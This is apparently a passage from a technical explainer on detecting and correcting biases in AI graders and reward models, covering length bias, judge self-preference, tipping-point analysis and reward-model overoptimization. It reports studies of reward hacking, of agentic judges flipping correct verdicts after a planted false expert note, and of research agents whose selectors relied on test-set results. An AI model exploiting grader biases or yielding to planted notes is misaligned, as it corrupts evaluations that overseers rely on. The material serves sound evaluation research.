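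Researchers now also use rewritten answers to train reward models. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025), for example, prompts a language model to improve one attribute of an answer, preserve everything else, and then check that it has done so.

### Fitting a statistical model to the scores

Regression needs no rewriting and can use scores that already exist. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, set out a framework for this at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. It fits a Bayesian regression to the scores that several graders, both human and automated, give to the same answers. One version, for scores from 1 to 10, is

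φ = β0 + β1[grader] + β2 × LLM + β3[item] + β4[grader, item]

Here φ is the answer's position on a hidden continuous scale. The regression also estimates the cut-offs that divide this scale into ten scores, so the step from 5 to 6 can differ in size from the step from 9 to 10. The coefficient β1 is a grader's leniency relative to the average grader. The variable LLM is +1 if language model A wrote the answer and −1 if model B did, so the gap between the two models is 2β2. An item is a question, and β3 shows whether answers to it tend to score high or low. The interaction β4 shows whether a grader is unusually generous or harsh on a given question.

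The coefficients are in log-odds. If β2 is 0.3, the gap between the writers is 0.6, so an answer from model A has exp(0.6), or about 1.8, times the odds of scoring above any given mark. Each coefficient also has a 95% credible interval, which contains the true value with 95% probability if the model's assumptions hold. From an interval of 0.1 to 1.1 for the gap, we could conclude that A scores higher, but not whether the difference is trivial or large. The publisher needs the same information about b, because a search may be stable if b is at the low end of its interval but unstable if b is at the high end.

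Dubois and colleagues illustrate the model with simulated scores for four questions, each answered 25 times by each of two language models. The graders disagree so much that a standard measure of agreement, Krippendorff's alpha, is below zero. The coefficients show that this is because human graders are consistently more generous than automated ones, while the interactions between graders and questions are close to zero. Agreement rises substantially once the analysis subtracts each grader's leniency.

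This kind of disagreement wouldn't affect a search, because the same shift in every candidate's score leaves the ranking unchanged. What matters to a search is a preference that distinguishes between candidates for the same question. Dubois and colleagues give a model for one such preference, which applies when graders choose between two answers:

log-odds of preferring the first answer = β0 + β1[LLM pair] + β2[grader] + β3[grader] × length difference

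The slope β3 measures how strongly each grader's choices depend on length, which reflects the size of the bias b relative to the grader's random error. For example, if the publisher's grader adds half a point per hundred words and its random error has a standard deviation of 4 points, its choices between equally good answers will have a slope of about 0.14 per hundred words. If the publisher averages sixteen gradings of each answer, the random error shrinks and the slope rises to about 0.6, although b is unchanged.

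This model also has no term for the quality of an individual answer. If longer answers really are better, the slope includes the credit they deserve, just as the line fitted through scores and lengths does. Including human graders in the data helps because, if they judge quality fairly, their slope shows how much credit length deserves, and any excess in the automated grader's slope is bias. But people may also be swayed by length. If their choices are noisier than the automated grader's, their slope will also be flatter, which makes the automated grader look more biased than it is. *Skewed Score* uses only simulated data, so it shows how to measure bias but not how much bias real graders have.

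### Looking for biases that nobody listed

Rewriting and regression both require someone to name the property first. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains language models to suggest properties. The explainer receives a prompt and two answers that a reward model scored differently, and describes behaviours that might account for the gap. A second language model then tests each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer and removing it from the higher-scoring one. If the description is right, the first edit should raise that answer's score and the second should lower the other's. Further training on the results teaches the explainer to prefer descriptions that pass both tests.

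Each test compares a rewrite with the original, so it has the weakness that RATE was designed to correct. Requiring both tests gives some protection. If rewriting always tidies an answer and so raises its score, the addition test becomes easier to pass but the removal test harder.

He and colleagues evaluated the explainers on 300 new pairs of answers, with three descriptions for each pair. For FsfairX, the best explainer's descriptions passed both tests 48.4% of the time, compared with 35.6% for GPT-4o and 21.1% for a method that used a fixed list of attributes. Some of these passes will be luck, because almost any rewrite moves the score up or down.

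They then applied the method to 50 pairs scored by a reward model based on Mistral-7B, and identified six suspected biases:

- padding
- polished wording
- repeating the user's details back to them
- adding neighbouring topics
- assertive phrasing
- precise-sounding statements of uncertainty

Rewriting can show that the reward model favours these features, but not that favouring them is wrong. A statement of uncertainty, for example, may be useful to the reader. He and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to help filter the list, so its assessments of quality may have influenced what counted as a bias.

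To test whether the list was useful, they retrained three reward models on pairs in which the worse answer had one of these features. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 70.2% to 77.8% on a benchmark that measures resistance to superficial features. Training instead on the same amount of ordinary preference data raised it to 74.8%, so targeting the six biases accounts for about three of the 7.6 points gained. It accounts for 2.5 of the 8.5 points gained by the Mistral model, and 0.4 of the 1.0 point gained by the third model, which was already more accurate.

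*BiasReducer* (Liu, Miao et al., 2026) starts from a fixed list of biases, including length, formatting, confidence, hedging, sycophancy and emoji, and identifies which ones matter for a new set of answers. For each property, the method uses natural differences between answers and deliberate rewrites to learn a signal inside the reward model that tracks it. A separate term captures the changes that all rewrites share, which serves a similar purpose to RATE's second rewrite. The method also learns an edit to the reward model's final layer that makes the model depend less on the property.

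Given new answers, BiasReducer ranks the properties by how strongly the score varies with each signal and by how much each edit changes the scores. It doesn't need labels showing which answers are better, and with 200 examples it made the same choice as with the full data in 97% of trials. But the ranking has the same problem as the fitted line, since a property may vary with the score only because it also varies with quality.

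Combining several edits raised the accuracy of five reward models on three bias benchmarks by an average of 8.3, 18.0 and 6.9 percentage points, respectively. The 18-point gain was on a test that sets style against human preference. Average accuracy on its pairs rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, which is still only about as good as random guessing.

Liu and colleagues also checked whether the edits changed what a search produces. They trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, with GRPO, once using the original Mistral-based reward model and once using the edited version. Its average answer grew from 274 words to 331 with the original and to 285 with the edited version. Claude Sonnet 5, as an independent judge, rated the answers trained with the edited version slightly higher for quality, at 4.53 out of 10 against 4.29. A second small model, from the Llama family, also wrote shorter answers when trained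 with the edited version, with almost no difference in quality. In best-of-n searches with up to 256 candidates, the edited version selected less wordy answers of similar quality. This is good evidence that the original reward model's biases affected the results of these searches. The quality ratings are less certain, because Claude Sonnet 5 may share some of the reward model's errors.

### Two studies of current judges

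Companies often use general-purpose language models as judges. Pagan, Ebling and colleagues (2026) tested such models as recruiters in *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models*. Eleven language models each wrote a cover letter for every one of fifty candidates for each of ten jobs. Nine of the eleven then scored the candidates from 1 to 10 on the CV alone, the letter alone, and both together. With four repetitions, this came to 414,000 evaluations. Because all eleven models wrote letters for every candidate, comparing one candidate's scores across letters isolates the effect of the writer.

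When the judges saw only the letter, letters by Gemini 3.5 Flash scored on average 0.45 points above the candidate's mean, and letters by Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, scored 0.53 below it. When the judges also saw the CV, the largest average advantage fell to 0.12 points. Some judges also favoured their own letters. DeepSeek V4 Flash did so by 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 showed almost no such preference.

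Gaps of this size were enough to change shortlists. Pagan and colleagues had each judge rank the fifty candidates for a job by CV alone. They then gave the top 25 candidates letters from one model and the bottom 25 letters from another, and had the judge rank everyone again. When both groups had letters from the same model, between 7.6% and 9.5% of the original top 25 dropped out of the top half. In the worst of the 110 pairings of different models, a further 7.3% dropped out, or about 1.8 candidates in 25. Picking the highest of 110 results probably exaggerates the effect a little.

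A regression on nineteen features of the letters showed that the judges rewarded similarity to the job advertisement most strongly. Whether that is a bias depends on what the employer wants to measure. A letter that closely addresses the advertisement may be a better letter, but choosing different writing software doesn't make the applicant a better candidate. The study did not compare its ranking of candidates with human recruiters' judgements, and none of the candidates had applied for these jobs.

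Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, studied agentic judges, which can run code and query databases to check another AI system's work. They tested four judges on five datasets of tasks with known outcomes. Each judge assessed the work three times on its own, then three times with a false note saying that an expert had already reached the opposite verdict. The majority verdict in each set counted. The note overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, depending on the judge and dataset. Across all five datasets, it overturned 18% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct verdicts. Majority voting should remove most chance reversals, but on borderline tasks two sets of three runs might disagree even without the note.

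A panel of three language models classified the harmful reversals. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's cases, the judge had investigated as before and reached the right conclusion, then changed its verdict to match the note. Both Claude judges also reversed more often when they took more steps. Brown and colleagues interpret this as a sign that more investigation doesn't protect these judges. But harder tasks may take more steps and also make a judge easier to sway, so the correlation doesn't show that extra checking does harm.

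Adding a one-line instruction not to rely on earlier reviews cut Sonnet's harmful reversals from 18% to 5%. But when Sonnet's original verdict was wrong, the instruction also reduced how often the opposing note led it to the right one, from 30% to 12%. A search that passes a first screener's comments to its final judge faces the same trade-off, because the comments can include the screener's mistakes as well as its useful findings.

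### What these estimates can miss

Some properties can't be changed without changing others. A grader of research proposals might favour methods that sound familiar, but nobody can make a method much less familiar without changing the method itself. A regression can still include a measure of familiarity, but it then needs a separate measure of quality to distinguish their effects. Leaving a bias out of the regression can also distort the coefficients of the biases included. If the grader favours bullet points and long answers contain more of them, a regression without a term for bullet points will include part of their effect in the coefficient for length.

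An open-ended method such as RewardExplainer can only suggest behaviours that appear in the answers it examines. Fifty pairs would probably not include anything as rare as the faulty phrase in the earlier example, which appears in only one draft in a thousand.

Estimates from ordinary answers may also be wrong for the extreme ones that a search selects. If the publisher measures b on drafts of 200 to 800 words, the result is weak evidence about a draft of 2,000 words, where the bonus might level off, grow or become a penalty. Reber and colleagues found that the effect of a property can differ substantially between answers that already have it and answers that lack it. If a search tends to end with long answers, the effect among long answers is more relevant than the effect among short ones.

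The publisher could measure the bias again on the search's own top answers. Fitting a line to those answers' scores would underestimate the bias, because long answers could be selected with less quality. Rewriting the answers and comparing the new versions avoids that distortion. In an evolutionary search, the publisher would have to repeat the measurement as the drafts change, because an estimate from the first round may no longer hold by the tenth.

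## Which search results would change if the bias were corrected?

Once the publisher has an estimate of the length bonus, it can use arithmetic alone to find out which results depend on that bonus. It keeps every draft that the grader scored, along with the draft's score S and length A, and chooses a range of plausible values for the bonus. For each trial value c in that range, it computes a corrected score, S − cA, for every draft. It then records which draft comes first and how many of the original top k are still in the top k.

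The five drafts below have marks out of ten and lengths in hundreds of words.

| Draft | Score (S) | Length (A) | Corrected, c = 0.05 | Corrected, c = 0.08 | Corrected, c = 0.11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 8.6 | 9 | 8.15 | 7.88 | 7.61 |
| Q | 8.4 | 7 | 8.05 | 7.84 | 7.63 |
| R | 8.3 | 4 | 8.10 | 7.98 | 7.86 |
| T | 8.0 | 3 | 7.85 | 7.76 | 7.67 |
| U | 7.9 | 8 | 7.50 | 7.26 | 7.02 |

P wins on the raw scores and when c is 0.05. R wins when c is 0.08 or 0.11. The top two on the raw scores are P and Q. When c is 0.11, the top two are R and T, and P is fourth.

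Many searches discard the losing candidates, which can make this check impossible. The publisher only needs to keep the drafts that a correction could move into first place. P has 900 words, so if no draft is shorter than 200 words, a correction of up to 0.11 points per 100 words can raise a draft's score relative to P's by at most 0.77 points. The publisher can safely delete any draft that scored more than 0.77 points below P.

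### The tipping point

The exact value of c at which the winner changes follows from comparing two corrected scores. A rival j leads the winner w when S_j − cA_j is greater than S_w − cA_w, which rearranges to c(A_w − A_j) > S_w − S_j. If the rival is shorter, dividing by the difference in length gives the correction above which it leads. The tipping point is the smallest such value among all the shorter rivals:

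tipping point = least value of (S_w − S_j) / (A_w − A_j), over rivals j with A_j below A_w

P falls behind R at c = 0.06, behind Q and T at 0.10, and behind U at 0.70. R therefore takes the lead at 0.06 and keeps it until T overtakes it at 0.30. Q has the second-highest raw score but never leads, because R passes it at 0.033, before Q would pass P.

Suppose the publisher measures a bonus of 0.08, with a 95% interval from 0.05 to 0.11. The winner changes if the bonus is 0.08 but not if it is 0.05. If the uncertainty is roughly normal, the chance that the bonus exceeds 0.06 is about 90%. Choosing R also risks a smaller loss. It gives up 0.05 points if the bonus is really 0.05, while choosing P gives up 0.25 points if the bonus is really 0.11.

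These calculations treat the gap between P and R as exact. If each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 points, the standard deviation is 0.14 for the gap and 0.028 for the tipping point, which is almost half the tipping point itself. Because of the optimizer's curse, the true gap is also probably smaller than 0.3 points, and the true tipping point lower than 0.06. Regrading both drafts sixteen times and using only the new averages removes the curse and reduces the standard deviation of the tipping point to 0.007.

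Some graders penalise length, so c can be negative. The same formula then applies to rivals longer than the winner. No rival is longer than P, so no negative value of c would displace it.

### Choosing the corrections to try

A publisher who has measured the grader's bias can use the interval from that measurement, but borrowing a figure from another grader is risky. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of judge models, compared each judge's preference for longer answers with that of human annotators. GPT-4o-mini's preference was 11.3 points stronger than the annotators', while Phi-4-mini's was 2.0 points weaker. When the annotators rated two answers as tied and the judges did not, the judges picked the longer one 68.7% of the time, ranging from 53.6% in Yoruba to 79.4% in Spanish. A single value of c may therefore be wrong for a search that covers several languages. *Judging the Judges*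 also warns that a remedy calibrated on one company's models may not work on another's.

The property A can also describe how a candidate was presented to the judge. Many judges favour whichever answer appears first. In the MT-Bench data that *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) analysed, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared first far more often than second, so a preference for either position would help one model and hurt the other. The paper found that adding terms for the judges' biases to a ranking model of the same comparisons substantially changed the estimates of the models' abilities. A search can make the same correction later only if its archive records the order of presentation.

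### Why a high correlation is not enough

Researchers often summarise the effect of a correction as a correlation between the old and new rankings. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) adjusted one judge's scores to limit the effect of its sensitivity to formatting, and reports an 81% correlation with the original ranking. This is evidence that the scores still contain information, but a search depends mainly on the top of the ranking. In the five-draft example, the rank correlation between raw and corrected scores is 0.9 at c = 0.05, where P still wins, and 0.7 at c = 0.08, where it loses. In a pool of thousands, the correlation could be almost perfect whether or not the winner changed.

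In *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026), adding question length to the model of the judges left a ranking of 45 language models nearly unchanged, with a correlation of 0.9996 and no model moving more than one place. That correlation corresponds to three swaps between neighbours, which would change the result of a search only if one of them was at the top. The result also provides little evidence about bias towards long answers, because both answers in a comparison respond to the same question. Question length can affect how well a judge tells them apart, but it doesn't favour either answer.

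The change of winner is the more direct measure, and *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports it for judges that follow a marking scheme. The researchers ranked the candidate answers to each prompt twice, once with a fixed order within the scheme and once with the order balanced. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the judge with the least order bias, the top answer changed on 21–38% of prompts. The paper explains that reversals depend on how scores vary for each item and on the average direction of the bias. Some of these changes may be random reversals of near-ties. Ranking the answers twice with the same fixed order would show how many.

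### Soft selection

Tipping points are useful for analyzing a search that keeps only one winner. But when training penalizes drift, a small change in the bonus shifts the averages smoothly, and a simple formula gives the size of the shift.

As before, each candidate's probability is proportional to its base probability times exp(S/t), with a temperature t in place of the penalty strength β. With S = V + bA + e, raising b changes the logarithm of a candidate's probability at the rate (A − E[A])/t, where E[A] is the average length of the drafts currently selected. The A/t comes from the candidate's own score, and the E[A]/t from the requirement that all the probabilities add up to one. Drafts that are longer than average become more likely, and shorter ones less likely. Multiplying each candidate's change by its true value and averaging gives

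rate of change of E[V] with b = Cov(V, A) / t

The covariance is calculated over candidates as the search now selects them, and its sign can differ from that of the covariance in the original pool. Replacing V with A gives the growth in average length as Var(A)/t, which is never negative.

If the five drafts have equal base probabilities and t is 0.2, the search draws P about 60% of the time and R about 13%. Suppose the true bonus is 0.08, so the corrected scores at c = 0.08 are the true values. The covariance between true value and length is then about −0.03. Raising the bonus by 0.01 would lengthen the selected draft by roughly 18 words on average but lower its average true value by only about 0.0015 points, so in this case a large change in length is a poor guide to the loss of quality.

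The extreme case is a pool in which true value, length and random error are all independent. The weight exp(S/t) is then a product of separate factors, so the three stay independent after selection and the covariance is zero. A length bonus of any size makes the selected drafts longer without changing their average true value. In the earlier best-of-n calculation, a bonus of half a point per hundred words cost 0.30 points of true value among 10,000 drafts because the number of drafts was fixed and a longer draft could take the single place from a better one. With soft selection at a fixed temperature, the bonus instead makes the selected drafts drift further from the original pool. If the publisher raised t to keep the drift the same, true value would fall.

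To apply the formula, the publisher needs true values for a sample of selected drafts. If a doctor rates 100 of them, the correlation between rating and length will have a standard error of about 0.1. Even without ratings, the publisher knows that the rate cannot exceed sd(V) × sd(A)/t in either direction. The formula is reliable only for small changes in b, because larger changes also alter the covariance. As t approaches zero, the search again keeps only the top scorer, and its average true value jumps at each tipping point.

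### Several biases at once

A grader may favour long answers, bulleted summaries and a confident tone at the same time, so testing corrections one at a time can miss their combined effect. Suppose that P is the only draft with a bulleted summary. The publisher thinks the length bonus is either 0.02 or 0.05 and the summary bonus is either 0 or 0.1 points, with each pair of values equally likely. R wins if both bonuses are high, and P wins in the other three cases. Starting from the low values, raising either bonus alone doesn't change the winner.

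Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the corrections together. Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola (2005), in *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment*, proposed this kind of analysis for composite indicators, which combine several statistics into one score for ranking countries. Applied to a search, the method draws a set of corrections at random from their plausible ranges, re-scores the archive, records an outcome Y, and repeats this many times. Y might be 1 if the winner changes and 0 if it doesn't, or it might be the original winner's new rank. Each correction c_i then has two Sobol indices, whose name comes from the mathematician Ilya Sobol:

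- first-order index = Var(E[Y | c_i]) / Var(Y)
- total index = 1 − Var(E[Y | every correction except c_i]) / Var(Y)

The first-order index is the share of the variance of Y that would disappear on average if the analyst learned the exact value of c_i. The total index is the share that would remain on average if the analyst learned the exact values of all the others instead.

In the example, Y is 1 in one case out of four, so its variance is 3/16. Y is always 0 when the length bonus is low and averages 1/2 when it is high. These two averages have a variance of 1/16, so the first-order index for length is 1/3. The summary bonus has the same index by symmetry. The remaining 1/3 of the variance comes from the interaction between the two bonuses, so each has a total index of 2/3.

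These figures show which bias the publisher should measure more carefully. A correction with a total index near zero can take any value in its range without affecting the result much. The calculation requires no new grading. For k biases and N random draws, the standard method re-scores the archive N(k + 2) times, so six biases and 1,000 draws would take 8,000 passes.

However, the indices depend on the ranges, so a bias can dominate because nobody has measured it and its range is wide. The usual interpretation also requires the corrections to vary independently. If long answers tend to contain more bullet points, a regression that overestimates the length bonus will often underestimate the bullet-point bonus, and vice versa. The publisher should then draw the two corrections from their joint distribution, but the indices will no longer divide the variance neatly between them.

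### A bias that nobody recorded

Re-scoring can't correct for a property missing from the archive, but an analyst can ask how strong its effect would have to be to overturn a result. Cinelli and Hazlett (2020), in *Making sense of sensitivity*, give a way to do this for regressions. They start from a standard formula for the error from leaving out a relevant variable, which they summarise as the variable's "impact times its imbalance". Impact is how strongly the omitted variable is related to the outcome, and imbalance is how much it differs between the groups being compared. They then express both relationships as shares of variance, so an analyst doesn't have to choose units for an unmeasured variable.

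Suppose the archive has 1,000 drafts, some by an old drafting model and some by a new one. After adjustment for length, the new model's drafts score 0.2 points higher, and this estimate is five times its standard error. The publisher suspects that the new model merely writes in a confident tone that the grader likes. Let f be the estimate divided by its standard error, divided again by the square root of the regression's degrees of freedom, here about 1,000. Cinelli and Hazlett's robustness value is

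RV = ½ × (√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²)

With f at 0.158, the robustness value is 14.6%. Tone could account for the whole advantage if it explains at least 14.6% of the remaining variation both in the scores and in which model wrote the draft, but not if it explains less than 14.6% of each.

In this example, the single figure makes the result look more robust than it is. Language models often have recognisable styles, so tone might explain half of the variation in which model wrote the draft. Tone would then need to explain only 2.5% of the remaining variation in scores to remove the advantage. Collecting more drafts wouldn't make the result more robust to such a bias, because f depends on the share of variation in scores that the choice of model explains, which doesn't grow with the sample.

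Cinelli and Hazlett judge whether a strong omitted variable is plausible by comparing it with a measured one. Their example is a survey from Darfur in which people who had been injured in attacks on their villages held more favourable attitudes towards peace. The robustness value was 13.9%, but a weaker omitted variable, explaining 7.6% of the remaining variation in both injury and attitudes, would have made the estimate statistically insignificant. They argue that, within a village, gender was probably the strongest influence on who suffered violence, because the attackers targeted women for sexual assault. An omitted variable as strong as gender would leave at least 77% of the estimated effect. One three times as strong would leave at least 32%, but the result might no longer be statistically significant.

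The publisher could make the same comparison with length by asking whether tone might matter more than length. But *Assessing Omitted Variable Bias* (2022) reports that some earlier sensitivity methods can mislead when the measured variables are correlated with the omitted one, as length and tone could easily be. Cinelli and Hazlett's version applies only to the part of the omitted variable that the measured ones don't linearly explain.

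The robustness value concerns an average difference between groups of drafts. For a single winner, the gap between corrected scores serves a similar purpose. At c = 0.08, R leads P by 0.10 points, so P would be the better draft again if R had received an unrecorded bonus of more than 0.10 points for something P lacks. The length correction changed the same gap by 0.40 points, four times as much.

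### Results that depend on a few judgements

Some searches choose a winner from pairwise comparisons instead of scores. The Bradley–Terry model is the usual way to turn these comparisons into a ranking. It gives each competitor a strength θ and sets the probability that i beats j to 1/(1 + exp(θ_j − θ_i)). In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) asked how few comparisons someone would need to delete to change the winner. They tested leaderboards of language models, but the same check would work for any set of candidates.

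Trying every set of deletions would take far too long, so for each pair of models, the method estimates how much the gap in strength would change if a given vote counted slightly less. It then deletes the votes that do most to preserve the gap and fits the ranking again. Refitting confirms any reversal the method finds, but the method can miss others. Checking about 50,000 votes took less than three minutes on a laptop-class processor.

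On Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare answers, deleting two of 57,477 votes was enough to change the top model. Both were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview to models ranked 43rd and 45th, and deleting them moved it from second place to first. When a language model did the judging, it took nine deletions out of 49,938 votes. MT-Bench was much more robust, and changing its top model required deleting 92 of 3,355 votes (2.7%) with human judges and 40 of 2,400 with a language model. Huang and colleagues suggest that its expert annotators and carefully written questions may explain this. They also found that narrow gaps between models are easier to reverse, and MT-Bench, with only six models, may have had a wider gap at the top.

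If deleting a few votes changes the leader, that is evidence of a near-tie rather than of biased votes. The same method changed the top team in a basketball ranking by deleting 17 of 109,892 games, and those games are decided by points rather than a judge's taste. The method looks for the most influential votes, and deleting two at random from Chatbot Arena would almost never change the leader. But a systematic bias can push thousands of votes in the same direction, so a ranking that survives the deletion of 1% of its votes is still poorly protected if a preference for long answers affects 10% of them.

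### Changing what the evaluator sees

Subtracting cA assumes that the bias adds points to a score. Some evaluators read several long reports and pick the best, so there is no score to correct. The alternative is to keep the candidates fixed, change one piece of information about them, and see whether the evaluator picks a different one.

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, did this with two systems that automate machine-learning research, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. Each system tries many experiments and uses a language model as its reward function to choose which to develop further or report. Researchers should make such choices using training and validation results and use a separate test set only once, at the end, but both reward functions had access to the test results.

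Luo and colleagues collected 20 research projects for each system and took five experiments from each project that ranked in the same order on training and validation data as on test data. They made a second version of each project in which they reversed only the test results, so that the experiment that did best on training and validation data had the worst test result. Each reward function chose from each version of every project ten times, making 200 trials in each condition.

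| Experiment chosen | Original test results | Reversed test results |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, best on training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% |
| Agent Laboratory, worst on training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% |
| The AI Scientist v2, best on training and validation | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| The AI Scientist v2, worst on training and validation | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Only the test results changed, so they must have influenced the choice, and in The AI Scientist v2 they often outweighed all the other evidence. The experiment doesn't show how often this dependence changes what the systems report in normal use. In real projects, the test results often agree with the other results, so a system may select the same experiment whether or not its reward function uses the test set. Hiding the test results in ordinary projects would measure how often the selection changes. The 200 trials also came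 from only 20 projects, so they give less information about how projects differ than 200 separate projects would.

### Candidates that the archive doesn't contain

In both research systems, the chosen experiment can become the starting point for the next ones, so a different choice would have led to experiments that were never run. The same is true of any iterative search, so re-scoring its archive shows which existing candidates a corrected evaluator would prefer, but not what the search would have produced with that evaluator from the start.

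Re-scoring the archived drafts can recover much less than rerunning the search with a corrected grader. In the earlier example of ten rounds with 100 drafts each, a bonus of half a point per hundred words left the final winner 20.5 points of true value above the starting average. Without the bonus, each round would have added 2.24 points instead of 2.05, for a total of 22.4, so the bias reduced the gain by 1.9 points. If the publisher only re-scores the archive, the best draft will almost certainly still come from the last round, and all the drafts in that round descend from nine winners that the biased grader chose. Re-scoring therefore improves only the last of the ten choices and recovers about 0.2 points, a tenth of the loss. The selected draft is still about 920 words longer than the starting average, whereas a corrected search would have added no length on average.

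Estimates from an archive can also exaggerate sensitivity to bias. If a mathematical problem has one best construction, searches with different evaluators may all eventually reach it, even if correcting the bias changes the winner of every early round.

The remedy is to run a small version of the search in pairs, with one run using the original scores and the other using the corrected scores, S − cA. Both runs use the same starting candidates and random seeds. A judge who doesn't know which run produced which answer then compares the winners for true value. The winners vary by chance from run to run, so the bias's effect is estimated as the average difference in true value over many pairs.

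Matching the seeds removes some of this luck, so fewer runs are needed. In the ten-round example, the final true value varies between runs with a standard deviation of about two points. If the final values of matched runs have a correlation of 0.5, sixteen pairs measure the average difference with a standard error of 0.5 points, which is enough to detect a loss of 1.9. Without matching, the same precision would take about 32 pairs. The sixteen matched pairs still require 32 runs of 1,000 drafts each, which is 32 times as much drafting and grading as the original search.

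Smaller rounds need less computing. With ten drafts per round instead of 100, the loss over ten rounds is 1.2 points, and about 55 matched pairs would detect it as clearly as before. That takes only 11,000 drafts, but the human judge has to assess 110 final answers instead of 32. If a doctor's time costs more than computing, the larger runs may be cheaper overall. The publisher would also have to scale the result up to the full search, using the factor m(n) from the normal case, and a rare fault, such as the phrase that earns 20 points, is less likely to appear in a small run.

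Using fewer rounds per run doesn't reduce the total number of rounds needed in this example. The effect shrinks in proportion to the number of rounds, while the variation due to luck shrinks only with its square root, so shorter runs require more pairs. Shorter runs also miss any bias that takes over late, when quality has stopped improving. To test for that, the publisher can save the population of drafts partway through the original search and start the paired runs from there.

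Exact matching is often impossible with commercial language models, which may give different outputs for the same seed. The publisher can still copy the first round's drafts into both runs and reuse the grade of any draft that appears in both. This keeps the runs identical until the correction first changes a choice. After that, their drafts diverge and matching helps less and less.

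## Can a surrogate model stand in for the true judge?

Paired searches take a lot of computing and a lot of a doctor's time, and a surrogate model can reduce either. One kind stands in for the doctor, so that the publisher can see how much a biased grader worsens the results across thousands of drafts, but it may share the grader's bias. The other kind stands in for the search and predicts how it would end under biases that nobody has tried, but it may miss a sudden change in what the search finds.

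### A reward model in place of the doctor

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, introduced the usual way to replace the true judge. They treated one large reward model as the truth and called it the gold reward model. The experiment has four steps:

1. A language model writes pairs of answers to many prompts. The gold model scores both answers in each pair, and the higher-scoring one counts as preferred.
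2. The experimenters train a smaller reward model, the proxy, on these preferences.
3. A search selects answers by their proxy scores, with more and more selection pressure.
4. The gold model scores the selected answers.

The proxy learns from a limited number of preferences, as a real grader might, but here the experimenters can look up the "true" value of every answer. The gold model had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion. Most proxies learned from 90,000 comparisons.

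As selection pressure increased, the average gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", a small proxy choosing among ten candidates picked "A sponge" (gold score 0.48). With 100 candidates, it picked an answer about a tornado (−0.34), and with 30,000, one about a pothole (0.55). The gold model rated the pothole answer above the correct one, so it too is only a stand-in for the truth.

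Results for a single prompt jump around like this, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Gao and colleagues describe them using d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the search's outputs and the starting model's. For best-of-n, that divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. The average gold score, measured from the starting model's average, is then

- for best-of-n: d × (α − βd)
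- for reinforcement learning: d × (α − β log d)

Each method has its own α and β, which can depend on the proxy. A larger α makes the gold score rise faster at first, and a larger β makes it start falling sooner. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the reinforcement-learning curve at d = exp(α/β − 1). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the best-of-n gold score would peak at 1.25 with about 1,400 candidates and fall to 1.16 by 60,000. Halving β would move the peak to about 200 billion candidates, so in practice more search would always help.

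Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The formula's first term has the same shape as the normal selection formula, in which true value rises roughly with the square root of log n. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the second term to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy might keep rewarding length even when extra length no longer improved the answers.

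Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they could be used under more selection pressure. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance. A larger drafting model started from a higher gold score than a smaller one, but its score peaked at almost the same divergence. In reinforcement learning, penalizing drift had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the training settings.

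The publisher can draw such a curve for its own grader from one stored pool. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) gives the formula. The publisher sorts the N answers from the lowest score to the highest. The answer in position i has the highest score in a random subset of n answers with probability C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Multiplying each answer's gold score by this probability and adding the results gives the average gold score for best-of-n.

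In the earlier example of drafts P, Q, R, T and U, suppose the scores corrected at c = 0.08 are the true values. A random draft is then worth 7.74 on average. Choosing the best draft by raw score gives 7.88 with either two drafts or all five, although the winner's raw score rises from 8.42 to 8.60. Choosing by corrected score gives 7.90 with two drafts and 7.98 with five. The bias therefore lowers the true value of the chosen draft by 0.02 points with two drafts and 0.10 with five.

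### How preference data limits the search

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of the amount of training data. Aouad and colleagues propose one in which the largest gain grows with √min(log M, K). Here M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy, and K is the divergence that the search is allowed, which is d² in the curves above. Their upper limit on the gain in true value is

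σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where σ is the standard deviation of true value and p is the fraction of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The part with K is the limit on selection pressure described earlier. The other part applies because M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a new prompt. The data contain no information about the rest, so no method can do better on average than picking the best of those 2pM.

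To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then had each proxy choose among up to 8,192 answers for each of 128 new prompts. For each proxy, they recorded the highest average gold score at any number of answers. A straight line in √log M explained 97.0–99.2% of the variation in these peaks (R²). When noise changed about a third of the preference labels, it explained 94.7–96.3%.

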